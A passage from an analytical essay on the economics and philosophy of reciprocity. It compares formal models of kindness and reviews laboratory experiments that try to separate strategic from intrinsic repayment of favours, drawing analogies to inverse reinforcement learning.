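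In Levine's model, a favour is evidence of character, so it should impress Beth more if Alan gave up more to do it. Her λ also depends on how altruistic she is herself. Levine keeps everyone's λ below 1, so Beth may give up 1 for Alan to gain 3, but she will never give up 1 for him to gain only 1, however good she thinks he is.

In *Tit for Tat* (1999), Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel derive the weighted sum from more basic assumptions. In standard game theory, a player's ranking of outcomes determines her ranking of strategies. Segal and Sobel drop this assumption, so Beth can rank her strategies differently depending on what Alan does. They require that if two of her strategies leave Alan equally well off, she prefers the one that is better for her. With the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies that she acts as if maximising her own payoff plus a weight times Alan's. The weight depends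 on his strategy and may be negative.

Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, add a condition under which the weight rises exactly when Beth considers Alan's behaviour nicer. They leave open what "nicer" means, but it could mean, for instance, that Alan's strategy gives her a higher maximum payoff or a higher guaranteed minimum. In the donation game, helping is nicer by both measures, because Beth gets at most 3 and at least 2 if Alan helps, compared with 0 and −1 if he refuses.

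One drawback of this generality is that when a player has only two strategies, her choices typically do not determine the weight. In the donation game, seeing Beth help shows only that λ is at least 1/3, since values of 0.4 and 4 would lead to the same choice. The 2008 paper also does not cover games in which players take turns, where Beth's view of Alan might change partway through.

The framework rules out one sort of repayment that philosophers take seriously. Suppose Beth walks to Alan's field, finds that he has already finished, and insists on doing an hour of useless work to show her thanks. The work lowers her payoff without raising his, so under the self-interest condition she should have stayed at home. Yet Berger argues that after an especially great kindness, only a return that involves an obvious sacrifice may adequately express gratitude. One could count Alan's pleasure at the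 gesture as part of his payoff, but then an observer who sees only the harvests can no longer calculate λ.

*Gratitude's Fitting Growth* argues that gratitude can fittingly increase when a benevolent act leads to good results that the benefactor hoped for only vaguely and could not foresee. If so, Beth's λ should sometimes rise years after the favour, even if Alan has done nothing more and Beth has learned nothing new about his character. A measure of kindness based only on what Alan intended at the time of the favour would not capture this increase.

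### Favours done for profit

Now suppose Alan moves first, and Beth is known to repay help with help and refusal with refusal. If Alan helps, they get 2 each, and if he refuses, they get 0 each. Under the version of Rabin's measure above, only the first outcome is efficient, because it is better for both, so the benchmark for Beth is 2. Alan's help gives her exactly 2, so its kindness is zero, and she has no reason to give up 1 to repay it.

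If Alan instead expects Beth to keep what she gets, he expects helping to lower his payoff by 1 and leave her with 3. The efficient outcomes now give Beth either 3 or 0, so the benchmark is 1.5 and his help has a kindness of 1.5. If her y is above 2/9, she wants to repay him. Alan's help therefore deserves repayment only if he did not expect any, which is an awkward result for a theory of reciprocity.

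Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's notion of efficiency avoids it. They discard an option only if some alternative is at least as good for both players whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. Refusing is not discarded, because Alan would do better by refusing if Beth were someone who keeps everything. The benchmark for Beth is then the midpoint of 2 and 0, which is 1, so Alan's help has a kindness of 1 and she repays it if y exceeds 1/3. On this account, helping somebody who will certainly repay still counts as kind, as long as a different sort of person could have taken advantage. Netzer and Schmutzler point out that this is odd, because Alan may know what Beth will do and be giving up nothing for her.

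Netzer and Schmutzler use Rabin's notion of efficiency to study two-player games with a finite number of stages, no chance events and moves that both players can see. One player cares only about his own payoff, and the other also cares about intentions. They prove that in every equilibrium of any such game, neither player is kind to the other, and that both are strictly unkind if their interests conflict over the efficient outcomes. The benchmark for kindness can be any payoff strictly between the best and worst efficient payoffs, not just the midpoint.

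The proof depends on the selfish player taking as much as he can, given what his partner will do. When the efficient outcomes differ in how much they give her, he therefore leaves her with no more than the smallest of those amounts, which is below any benchmark between the smallest and the largest. She recognises this as unkind and responds unkindly.

They apply this to an employer who offers a worker a bonus if a project worth 3 succeeds. The worker's effort is the probability of success. As her concern for reciprocity grows, they find:

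| Worker's y | Bonus | Effort | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.38 |

In the model, the employer raises the bonus to limit how severely the worker punishes him for his selfishness, although the higher bonus and harder work look like an exchange of gifts from outside. Reciprocity increases their combined payoff, but a selfish employer does best with an altruistic worker, second best with a selfish one, and worst with a reciprocal one.

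The result depends on one player being selfish and on how kindness is measured. If both players care about reciprocity, mutual kindness is possible again, as Rabin showed. With Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure of kindness, it is possible even when one player is selfish. I would take the theorem as evidence that a theory goes wrong when it gives no credit for a favour that benefits the giver, not as evidence that workers resent generous employers.

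### Mixed motives

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich (2025), in *Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous*, propose that people discount a favour that profits the person doing it, but don't dismiss it. In their model, helping somebody at a cost to oneself scores 1 for kindness, and helping while also profiting scores 1 − θ. The value of θ varies from person to person, between 0 (full credit for the profitable favour) and 1 (no credit). This is close to the philosophers' view that hoping for a return can reduce the gratitude owed without always cancelling it.

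They tested the idea online with 6,983 American adults who passed attention checks. The first player could either take a sum of money, leaving the second player with nothing, or let the second player divide 70 cents. The second player could keep 20 cents and give 50, or keep 50 and give 20. In one version, the first player gave up 70 cents to let the second player decide, so he was certain to lose money. In another, he gave up 35 cents and would profit if the second player was generous. In a third, he made no decision.

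Second players chose the generous split 59.2% of the time when the first player had given up 70 cents, 50.7% when he had given up 35, and 19.8% when he had done nothing. Rabin's theory predicts no difference between the last two figures, while Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's predicts no difference between the first two. Both predictions failed, Rabin's by 30.9 percentage points and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's by 8.5. The potentially profitable 35-cent favour produced nearly four fifths of the extra generosity that the costly 70-cent one did.

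The favour was barely profitable, however. Given how often second players were generous, handing over control earned the first player about 35.2 cents on average, compared with 35 for keeping it. A second player who guessed these odds could reasonably have seen the handover as a gamble taken partly for her benefit. She might give less credit for a favour that was certain to earn the first player a large profit.

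The results are also hard to explain with Levine's model. The generous split costs the second player 30 cents and gives the first player 30 cents more, so choosing it requires a λ above 1, which Levine excludes. But a fifth of the people who had received no favour also chose it, so the problem may be his limit on altruism rather than the idea that people reward good character. In Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's alternative model, a person feels good about repaying kind treatment and bad about failing to, and the difference between the two feelings can outweigh the money. She then values the act of repaying as well as the other person's welfare.

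### Repaying under pressure

A person may also feel bad about not repaying a favour because somebody is watching or expects it. She may then return the favour, though she would have preferred never to face the choice. Similarly, the farmer may return his neighbour's help because he can't bear to be seen staying at home, even though he gains no future harvest by it and doesn't value repaying his neighbour.

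Malmendier and colleagues looked for this motive by letting some people avoid deciding whether to share. In their experiment at Berkeley, one student decided how much of $10 to share with another. In some pairs, the other student had first decided whether to share $1 of a $2 sum. Neither knew then that a second decision would follow, so the early gift could not have been an attempt to get something back. Some of the students with $10 could also leave with all the money, in which case the other student would never learn that there had been anything to share.

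| | Average shared, no way out | Average shared, with a way out |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decision | $2.00 | $1.21 |
| Partner had shared | $2.39 | $1.71 |
| Partner had refused to share | $0.70 | $0.31 |

Even among those who had received a gift, 32% opted out. People who valued repayment for its own sake would have had no reason to do so, so some of what looks like reciprocity must be a response to pressure.

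Pressure explains less of the extra sharing that follows a gift. Students shared more after a gift whether or not they could leave, although the 39-cent rise among those who couldn't leave was too small to rule out chance. Malmendier and colleagues fitted a model with separate terms for inner motives and outside pressure, and found that a gift strengthened the inner motive but left the pressure about the same. They estimated that 52% of people would return a favour to a kind partner who would never find out, compared with 31% who would share with a stranger in complete anonymity. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as that nobody wants to give away more than half.

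An inner motive to repay need not involve warmth toward the giver. Malmendier and colleagues cite evidence that people reciprocate even when the giver's only purpose was to get something back. A sense of obligation to return whatever one receives explains this more easily than a wish to reward good intentions or good character. Someone who feels obliged in this way might repay a salesman for a free sample in a round she knows is the last, even if nobody is watching and she understands why he offered it. She would be a terminal reciprocator by the economists' definition, though few philosophers would call her grateful.

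## What behaviour would tell the two apart?

Suppose Alan and Beth have helped each other at every harvest for years, and an observer has a complete record of who helped when. The observer may be unable to work out from this record whether Beth returns Alan's help for gain or for its own sake, however long the record grows.

### Two motives, the same moves

Suppose first that Beth is selfish. She believes Alan uses grim trigger, and she expects another harvest with probability 0.8, so she helps every time. If Alan defects, she expects him to keep defecting, so she stops helping too.

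Beth could instead be a terminal reciprocator who never thinks about the future. Her weight on Alan's payoff, λ, is 0.5 until he first defects and −0.3 from then on. Helping is worth 0.5 to her before that defection and −1.9 afterwards, so she too helps every time until Alan defects, then stops for good.

Both versions of Beth play grim trigger, so their moves match in every round of an ongoing game, whatever Alan does. Provoking her would show an observer her strategy but not her motive.

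Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes an agent's actions to infer the reward the agent is maximising. For example, helping is worth 10 in total to the selfish Beth, 2 today and 8 from later harvests, while refusing is worth 3. A Beth who thought only of today would make the same choice if helping a faithful partner were in itself worth 10 to her and refusing him 3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, in a fixed environment, any behaviour that is optimal for a far-sighted agent is also optimal for a short-sighted one with a suitable reward.

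Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much of an agent's reward function its behaviour leaves undetermined. They study agents that usually choose the better action, and choose a worse one less often the worse it is. Suppose Beth is such an agent and can be on good or bad terms with Alan. She has two actions in each situation, so her reward function consists of four numbers. Even a perfect record of her behaviour reveals only two numbers, which are how often she helps in each situation. An observer can still assume anything about how much she values being in each situation, counting everything it leads to, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and her behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the point to several strategic players, whose complete rewards an observer generally can't recover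 even from infinite data.

Someone who only wants to copy Beth can ignore this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that a program can imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward. But it matters for predicting what Beth will do when Alan retires. Cao and colleagues say that predicting an agent's behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing its actual rewards, and that rewards that merely fit its past behaviour may not be enough.

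### Values that explain everything

So far the terminal hypothesis has said that Beth cares about her own payoff and Alan's, with the weight on his depending on how he has treated her. If she can instead care about whole histories of play, including her own moves, then any strategy maximises some utility function, such as one that equals 1 if she follows the strategy and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. We could construct such a function for Beth even if she helped only on Tuesdays or cheated Alan whenever he was ill. Saying that she values acting this way would then only redescribe her behaviour.

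The instrumental hypothesis can become just as hard to refute. Sobel notes that the folk theorem places few restrictions on what a player can expect to receive later, so a theorist can nearly always find a future reward that would make today's choice profitable. If Beth helps at the last harvest, for example, the theorist can say that she may want a good reputation in the next village. This is why Sobel called it nearly impossible to reject an approach.

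He also considers preserving ordinary utility theory by redefining an outcome to include how it came about, including the options the other player passed up. He calls this "logically possible, but hardly useful". Critics say that such flexible theories explain everything and therefore nothing. He replies that researchers should test specific versions with definite parameters and try to cover many situations with a small number of them.

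The terminal hypothesis therefore needs limits before it predicts anything. Reasonable limits would let λ depend on what Alan did, what else he could have done and what he meant by it, but not on whether another harvest follows, who is watching or what Alan can do for Beth next. Beth would also have to carry the same λ from one situation to another. The hypothesis then fails if Beth returns Alan's help at a cost of 1 while harvests remain but refuses after identical treatment in a known last round, because a λ above one third cannot be her reason for helping. The instrumental hypothesis needs limits too, for example that Beth wants only her payoff in this game and believes what she hears about its length.

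Given these limits, an observer can learn more by changing the situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, and would produce the same behaviour everywhere. Others differ in substance but recommend the same behaviour in the observed environment. An experimenter can separate the second kind by choosing new environments, each of which rules out the rewards that don't fit the behaviour seen there. A small number of environments is enough if the experimenter is free to arrange how actions lead to new situations. A reward that is the same for every outcome can never be ruled out, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might behave in any way.

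### Taking away the reasons to help

A known last round removes any future gain, but defection in that round is easy to misread. If Alan and Beth move at the same time, Beth may defect because she expects Alan to, even if she likes to return kindness. Reuben and Suetens avoid this by having one player move first and asking the other to decide in advance for four cases: the first mover cooperates or defects, and the game continues or ends. The players learn which case applied only after both have decided. A second mover who returns cooperation only if the game continues is building a reputation, while one who also returns it when the game ends must have some other motive. The method can't fully identify the first mover's motive, because his choice still depends on what he expects the second mover to do. Deciding in advance might also change how people behave, so Reuben and Suetens ran control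 games without it.

Another test keeps the future harvests but makes Alan's help independent of what Beth does. Suppose Beth knows that Alan will help at every harvest whether or not she helps him. If she is selfish, she should stop helping at once, since she gets 3 each time by refusing and only 2 by helping. At δ = 0.8, the discounted totals are 15 and 10. If she only suspects that Alan will always help, she might keep helping in case she is wrong. Alan should also be someone who could have refused. If he is a machine with a fixed rule, or works under orders, his help isn't kind by any measure based on intentions, and a terminal reciprocator might exploit him as readily as a selfish player would.

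Anonymity keeps others from learning how a particular person behaved. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, had each subject draw a sealed envelope containing a key with a letter on it. Subjects used the letter instead of their names, and at the end they collected their money from lettered mailboxes while the experimenter was out of the room. A randomly chosen subject handled the forms. This procedure removes the chance to earn a good reputation and much of the pressure that makes some people share when others can see them. It works best for a single encounter. In an ongoing relationship, Alan will find out whether anyone came to his field even if nobody else does, so Beth can still gain by helping him.

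Experimenters also often compare people who keep the same partner with people who meet a new one each round. Cooperation is usually lower among strangers, but Reuben and Suetens point out that this has two possible explanations. Selfish players have less reason to cooperate with strangers, and players who like to match cooperation may expect less of it from strangers. Replacing the partner after a favour is more informative. Alan helps Beth, and Carol takes his place at the last harvest. Carol has never helped Beth but is known to have helped others. If Beth wants to repay Alan, that gives her no reason to help Carol, but if she wants to be good to good people, she should help Carol as willingly as she would have helped Alan.

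If the favour comes about by chance, Beth gets the same benefit, but nobody intended it. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) used this idea to study retaliation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Blount compared proposals from the player who stood to profit with proposals from a random draw or an outsider. According to Cox, people rejected random offers less often. The results for the outsider depended on how Blount asked people for their decisions. Gary Charness later used the same control in a game where the possible favour is an employer's wage offer. He found that workers gave less in return for a low wage if the employer had chosen it than if the employer had not.

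The last test is a control for plain altruism. In Cox's main game, two people start with $10 each. The first can send any part of his to the second, Cox triples it, and the second can send some back. If the first sends everything, he has nothing and she has $40. She might return money because she is grateful, generous, or dislikes being so much richer than he is. In the control, Cox gave other pairs the same unequal sums himself. This made it a dictator game, in which only one player has a choice. The second person could still give, but the first had made no decision for her to repay. Cox did not tell the subjects that other people's decisions had determined the sums, in case they tried to repay one person's kindness by giving to someone else.

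Subtracting what people give in the control from what they return in the main game leaves the part due to reciprocity. The averages were $2.06 and $4.94, so about two fifths of the money returned would probably have come back without any favour. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that different people played Cox's control and his main game. His subtraction therefore gives a group average and can't identify any one person's motive. Cox also reports a referee's objection that the two games might bring different norms or rules of thumb to mind, in which case the difference would not measure a single stable preference. He assumed that preferences belong to the person and left the alternative to later research.

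The table gives predictions for how Beth would act if she had only one motive, when helping costs her 1 and brings her partner 3. The last three tests also take place in a known last round. The character column is for a Beth who would not help an average stranger.

| Test | Gain | Terminal reciprocity | Unconditional altruism | Partner's character | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round, after her partner helped | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
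| Partner helps whatever she does | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| One anonymous meeting, after her partner helped | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| New partner who has been kind to others | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Depends on the cue |
| Chance produced the favour | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Probably helps |
| Dictator control, same wealth but no favour | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Probably refuses |

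Taking away the gain separates selfishness from the other four motives, which all still predict help. Doing so in three different ways adds little, because the predictions are the same each time. Terminal reciprocity can be identified only by a combination of rows, since it predicts helping Alan in the last round, refusing Carol, and refusing when the favour came from a coin toss. The habit column is the least certain because its predictions depend on what triggers the habit. If the trigger is having just received help, a lucky benefit that looks like a favour may be enough, but money from an experimenter may not look like one.

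### Putting a price on the motive

If Beth returns a favour of fixed size, the observer learns only a lower limit on her λ. The observer can learn more by varying c, the amount a player gives up to help. Suppose c is the same for both players and help is still worth b = 3 to whoever receives it.

A selfish player facing grim trigger will then give up as much as δb, and a terminal reciprocator who ignores the future will give up as much as λb. If δ and λ are both 0.5, each player's limit is 1.5, so measuring their limits exactly doesn't tell them apart. But if the chance of another round falls to 0.2, the selfish player's limit falls to 0.6, while the reciprocator's stays at 1.5.

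Beth may also care about both Alan and the future. If her λ stays the same while Alan keeps helping, the earlier condition for cooperating at a cost of 1 becomes, for any cost c,

(1 + λ)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − λc

and solving for c gives

c ≤ b(δ + λ)/(1 + δλ)

This equals δb if she cares nothing for Alan and λb if there is no future. With λ = 0.5 for both kinds of reciprocator, the highest costs they accept are:

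| Chance of another round, δ | Selfish | Reciprocator who ignores the future | Reciprocator who also counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Swapping δ and λ in the formula leaves the limit unchanged. Beth will accept a cost of up to 1.91 whether she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and Alan 0.2, or tomorrow 0.2 and Alan 0.5. The highest cost she accepts at a single δ therefore can't show how much of her willingness to help comes from each source. To separate them, the experimenter has to lower δ towards zero. The highest cost she still accepts, divided by b, then estimates λ. If she helps in a known last round at a cost of 1.4 and refuses at 1.6, λ lies between 0.47 and 0.53.

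Cao and colleagues prove that, for the agents they study, an observer who knows both discount factors can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different ones, provided that the reward stays the same. Someone studying Beth usually doesn't know her discount factors. If she is impatient and counts next year's harvest at half its value, a continuation probability of 0.8 affects her like a δ of 0.4, and an observer who used 0.8 would misjudge her λ. Her patience doesn't matter when there is no chance of another round, which is the main reason for reducing δ to zero.

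Subtracting the most a reciprocator will give up in the last round from the most she will give up earlier doesn't isolate the instrumental part, because the two motives overlap. At δ = 0.8, a reciprocator who counts the future will give up as much as 2.79 in the earlier round and 1.50 in the last. The difference is 1.29, but self-interest alone would have led her to give up as much as 2.40. For most of the amounts she will give up, either motive would be enough by itself.

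The last-round price also includes any goodwill Beth has towards everybody, which is α in λ = α + ρk. The ρk term is her response to Alan's kindness. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, she will pay up to 1.5 in the last round if Alan chose to help her. If a coin toss sent him to her field, k is 0 and she will pay up to 0.3. The difference of 1.2 is ρb, the part that depends on his kindness. A Beth who rewards good character could produce the same difference, so the experimenter would still need Carol.

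All this assumes that Beth believes the last round really is the last. Suppose she is selfish and has been told that Alan is leaving, but thinks there is a probability p that he will be back next year and will remember what she did. She will then help at any cost up to pb to stay on good terms. If helping costs 1, she needs to think his return at least one-third likely. If it costs 2.4, she needs to think it at least 80% likely. Disbelief is therefore a less plausible explanation for help at a high cost than at a low one. Reuben and Suetens gave their subjects control questions to check that they understood the game, but a person can understand a rule and still doubt that the experimenter will keep to it.

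*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a broader form of this problem for AI systems. An observer who doesn't know an agent's world model, its picture of how its actions lead to results, can often only narrow down what the agent might do in new conditions. Likewise, what Beth does in a supposed last round depends on what she wants and what she thinks will happen next.

### Changing what the act achieves

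Even if Beth is certain that Alan is leaving for good, she may help him out of habit. Psychologists test animals for habits with a method called outcome devaluation. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter takes it away from the lever and makes the food worthless to it, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food, so pressing can't teach it that the food has lost its value. If it presses much less than a rat that still wants the food, its pressing depended on the food it expected. If it presses just as much, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

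Beth's help keeps Alan willing to help her later and saves his corn, and the experimenter can devalue these two results separately. If Alan is leaving, his willingness to help later is worth nothing to her, and a selfish Beth stays at home. Now suppose that hail has also destroyed what was left of his crop, and Beth knows it. An hour in his field would lower her payoff by 1 and leave his unchanged, so a Beth who puts a weight on his payoff stays at home too, however large the weight. If she is acting from habit, she goes to the field in both cases.

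She has to decide before she has lived through any harvests under the new conditions. Otherwise a habit might fade because it no longer benefited her, and the observer would mistake this for a choice based on what the act achieves. This is easier to arrange with a trained program, because the experimenter can switch off learning to keep its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, from changing.

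An observer who skips this test can be badly misled. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the model an observer uses to infer its reward before the inference fails. If Beth helps from habit in the last round, the observer will conclude that her λ is at least one third. He will then wrongly predict that she stays at home after the hail.

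But if Beth works in the ruined field, that doesn't prove she is acting from habit, because she may value repaying Alan for its own sake. She would go there for either reason, even after every benefit has gone. Offering her another way to repay him might help tell the two apart. Suppose Alan needs a cart for his move, and lending him hers would be less work for her than a day in the field. If she wants to repay him, she has good reason to lend him the cart instead of working in the field, unless she thinks only a day's work will do. If she is acting from habit, she would still go to the field.

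## Which kind do people show in experiments?

In most laboratory games, people return fewer favours once they know they have reached the last round. Estimates of the share who still return them range from about a tenth to more than half, depending on what repaying costs, what counts as repayment, and what people believe about their helper's motive.

### Deciding in advance about the last round

Reuben and Suetens ran their experiment at Tilburg University in 2007 with 180 people. Each pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and each round had a 60% chance of being followed by another. Mutual cooperation earned each player 22 points, and mutual defection earned each 15. If only one player defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator 10. The main version had 30 second movers, who chose in advance how to respond to each possible first move in each kind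 of round. Cooperation rates in the control games were not detectably different, so this method probably did not change how people behaved.

With these payoffs, selfish players need a δ of at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or 0.61, to sustain cooperation. At 0.60, two players who know each other to be selfish should always defect. But under simplifying assumptions, a selfish second mover does better by cooperating to build a reputation if more than just 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators.

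The second movers chose these strategies:

| Strategy | Reply to cooperation while the game continues | Reply to cooperation in the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Cooperate | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | Varies | Varies | 13% |

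Unlike unconditional cooperators, strong reciprocators answer defection with defection. Reputation building accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative acts and strong reciprocity for 14%, so Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in the game was strategic.

The 6% figure understates how many people returned cooperation when they had nothing to gain. In the last round, 21% of second movers did so, compared with 48% while the game continued. About 5% would have cooperated in the last round whatever the first mover did, which leaves 16% who cooperated only in reply to cooperation. Some of these had odd strategies overall, such as the 6% of second movers who always defected while the game continued and reciprocated only in the last round. With 30 second movers, 6% is equivalent to fewer than two people and 16% to about five, so neither figure is precise.

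A second mover who repaid cooperation in the last round also gave up 11 points to give the first mover 12 more. She would do this only if she put a weight λ of at least 0.92 on his payoff. With a λ of 0.5, Beth would have defected in the last round, and her choices could have looked just like those of a selfish reputation builder.

Many first movers also treated the last round differently. In 42% of their choices they cooperated unless it was the last round, in 39% they defected whether or not it was the last, and in 14% they cooperated either way. Overall cooperation fell by 33 percentage points in the last round. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 of these points to first movers who expected second movers to defect, and 14 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically. Someone who saw only the moves could not have separated these two causes, and might have mistaken a first mover's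 expectation of defection for selfishness.

### Favours of different sizes

Cabral and colleagues let the size of the favour vary. In each period of their veto game, a computer drew a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, and the two payoffs added up to between 0 and 100. If both players accepted, they received these payoffs, and if either refused, both got nothing. For example, a player did her partner a favour if she accepted a loss of 20 so that he could gain 60.

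The researchers recruited 132 students at New York University, who each played ten games with δ = 0.8. To avoid very short games, they guaranteed the first six periods but reduced the stakes by a fifth from one to the next. After that, each period had a 20% chance of being the last. Some students kept the same partner for all ten games while others changed partners between games, and about half learned when a period was the last of its game.

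In the equilibrium that the researchers thought most natural, a selfish player accepts any loss of up to 27, however much her partner gains, because anyone who refuses such a loss receives no more favours. The threat of refusing every offer, including profitable ones, could in theory get selfish players to accept losses of up to 88.

Most students came close to using a threshold of this kind, but set it at smaller losses. The average threshold was about 19 for those with a fixed partner and 10 to 13 for those who changed partners. For 98 of the 132 students, only their own payoff detectably affected whether they accepted. Another 26 also took account of their partner's payoff, as an altruist would.

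To test for terminal reciprocity, Cabral and colleagues gave each partner a kindness score that rose when he accepted large losses and fell when he refused small ones. In their 2011 working paper, this score had a significant effect in only 5 of 121 individual regressions. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about six such results if past kindness had no effect on anyone. But each regression covered only about a hundred decisions, many of them about gains that almost anyone would accept, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

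The last periods give a more direct test. Students who changed partners between games and knew when each game was ending accepted 19.4% of losing offers in earlier periods and 11.2% in the last. The rate did not fall among students with a fixed partner, which makes sense because they were about to start another game with the same person.

The fall supports the instrumental explanation, but the last-period rate was still more than half the earlier one. Some of the remaining favours could come from terminal reciprocity, unconditional altruism or mistakes. The 11.2% is based on only 98 offers, with a loss of 2 counted the same as a loss of 50.

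The working paper also reports a slower effect of kindness. Among students who kept the same partner and did not know when games would end, those whose partner was kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the next five. The correlation between the partner's kindness and the student's threshold was −0.292, which is negative because a lower threshold means accepting a larger loss. The paper reports this as significant at the 5% level, although a correlation of that size would not normally be significant at that level with 30 students. A selfish player might also do larger favours for a partner who had proved likely to return them.

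Cabral and colleagues still conclude in the abstract of their 2014 article that people made sacrifices mostly for selfish, forward-looking reasons. They add that past kindness affects behaviour in "a more subtle way", which may refer to this gradual change in thresholds.

### When the second meeting is a surprise

Both experiments treat instrumental and terminal reciprocity as separate quantities. But the prospect of future gain might change how much terminal reciprocity people show. If Beth knows that Alan expects to need her next year, she may see his help as an investment and feel less inclined to repay it. Economists call it crowding out when an added incentive weakens an existing motive.

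Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, tested this with 196 people at the University of Stavanger. A sender received 100 units and could pass any number of them to a responder. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the responder, who also started with 100, could return as much as she liked. Each sender met four responders, then met the same four again. One group knew from the start that each pair would meet twice. The other group knew there would be a second part, but learned what it was only after the first.

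The table counts a pair as cooperating if the sender passed something and the responder returned more than he had passed.

| | Second meeting announced | Second meeting a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs cooperating in the first meeting | 72% | 47% |
| Trusted responders who repaid, second meeting | 34% | 62% |
| Pairs cooperating in both meetings | 26% | 35% |

People who expected to meet again cooperated more in the first meeting, as instrumental reciprocity predicts. Many responders in this group then kept the money in the second meeting, and senders lost an average of 22% of what they passed. In the group that didn't expect a second meeting, senders gained 28% in it. Both groups knew the second meeting was their last, so the prospect of a third can't explain this difference.

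Part of it can arise without anyone's motives changing. Suppose that some responders always repay and the rest are selfish. When everyone knows there will be a second meeting, selfish responders have reason to repay in the first, so repayment tells the sender little about whether a responder is selfish. When the second meeting comes as a surprise, repayment in the first is better evidence that the responder always repays. Senders responded accordingly. Each extra unit they got back in the first meeting was associated with passing 0.49 more units in the second when it was a surprise, compared with 0.37 when both meetings had been announced. Senders could therefore pass more to the responders who were more likely to repay.

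This model doesn't explain why 35% of pairs cooperated in both meetings when the second was a surprise, but only 26% did when they knew about both. It predicts that cooperation in both meetings will be at least as common when people know about both, because the share of responders who always repay should be the same in both groups and knowing about the second meeting should make senders at least as willing to trust them. Johnsen and Kvaløy take the result as evidence of crowding out, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. Senders may care less about rewarding repayment that looks strategic, or responders may see less point in repaying when it can't show that they are sincere.

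The evidence for crowding out is suggestive rather than strong. The statistical comparison treats pairs as independent, although each person belonged to four of them. The surprise also hardly changed the total amount responders returned, though it changed when they repaid and to whom. Over two meetings, they returned an average of 135 units when they knew about both and 136 when the second was a surprise.

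Other evidence suggests that people respond less warmly to self-interested favours. Johnsen and Kvaløy describe an experiment by Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini (2009) in which one player could give money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the players then swapped roles. Players reciprocated more strongly when the first giver had not known that the roles would be swapped. The effect can be modest, however, as it was in Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's online experiment.

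### Are generous people the ones who cooperate?

Another way to look for motives is to test whether people who are generous elsewhere also cooperate more in repeated games. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) studied 278 people who played a series of donation games with a 7/8 chance of another round. The computer reversed one move in eight, so a player could not be sure whether her partner had meant to defect. Everyone then divided $6 with a stranger who had not taken part. On average they gave $1.07, and 45% gave something.

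The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. At 1.5, the only equilibrium for selfish players is to defect in every round, but 54% of opening moves in the later games were cooperative. People who had given to the stranger cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than those who had not. At the higher ratios, where self-interest can sustain cooperation, 75% to 79% of opening moves were cooperative, and giving had no detectable relation to how often people cooperated. If anything, people who gave nothing were less likely to defect throughout.

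Most participants also said that earning points in the long run motivated their cooperation more than helping their partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting anyone. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise their own long-term payoff, and that altruism matters mostly when self-interest alone would not lead them to cooperate.

This result is better evidence against altruism than against terminal reciprocity. The stranger had done nothing for anyone, so how a person divides $6 with him measures α, her goodwill towards everybody, rather than ρ, how strongly she responds to kindness. A person with a low α and a high ρ would give the stranger nothing but still repay a partner who had cooperated.

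Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, put prosocial people together in some groups, selfish people together in others, and mixed the two in the rest. The prosocial groups sustained high levels of cooperation and did substantially better than the selfish ones, even when a longer future made cooperation attractive to selfish players.

These results can be reconciled with those of Dreber and colleagues. In a mixed population, selfish and prosocial players may cooperate about equally often, because selfish players have reason to imitate reciprocators and prosocial players have reason to guard against exploitation. A group made up entirely of one type would still behave quite differently from a group of the other.

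### Calculation or habit?

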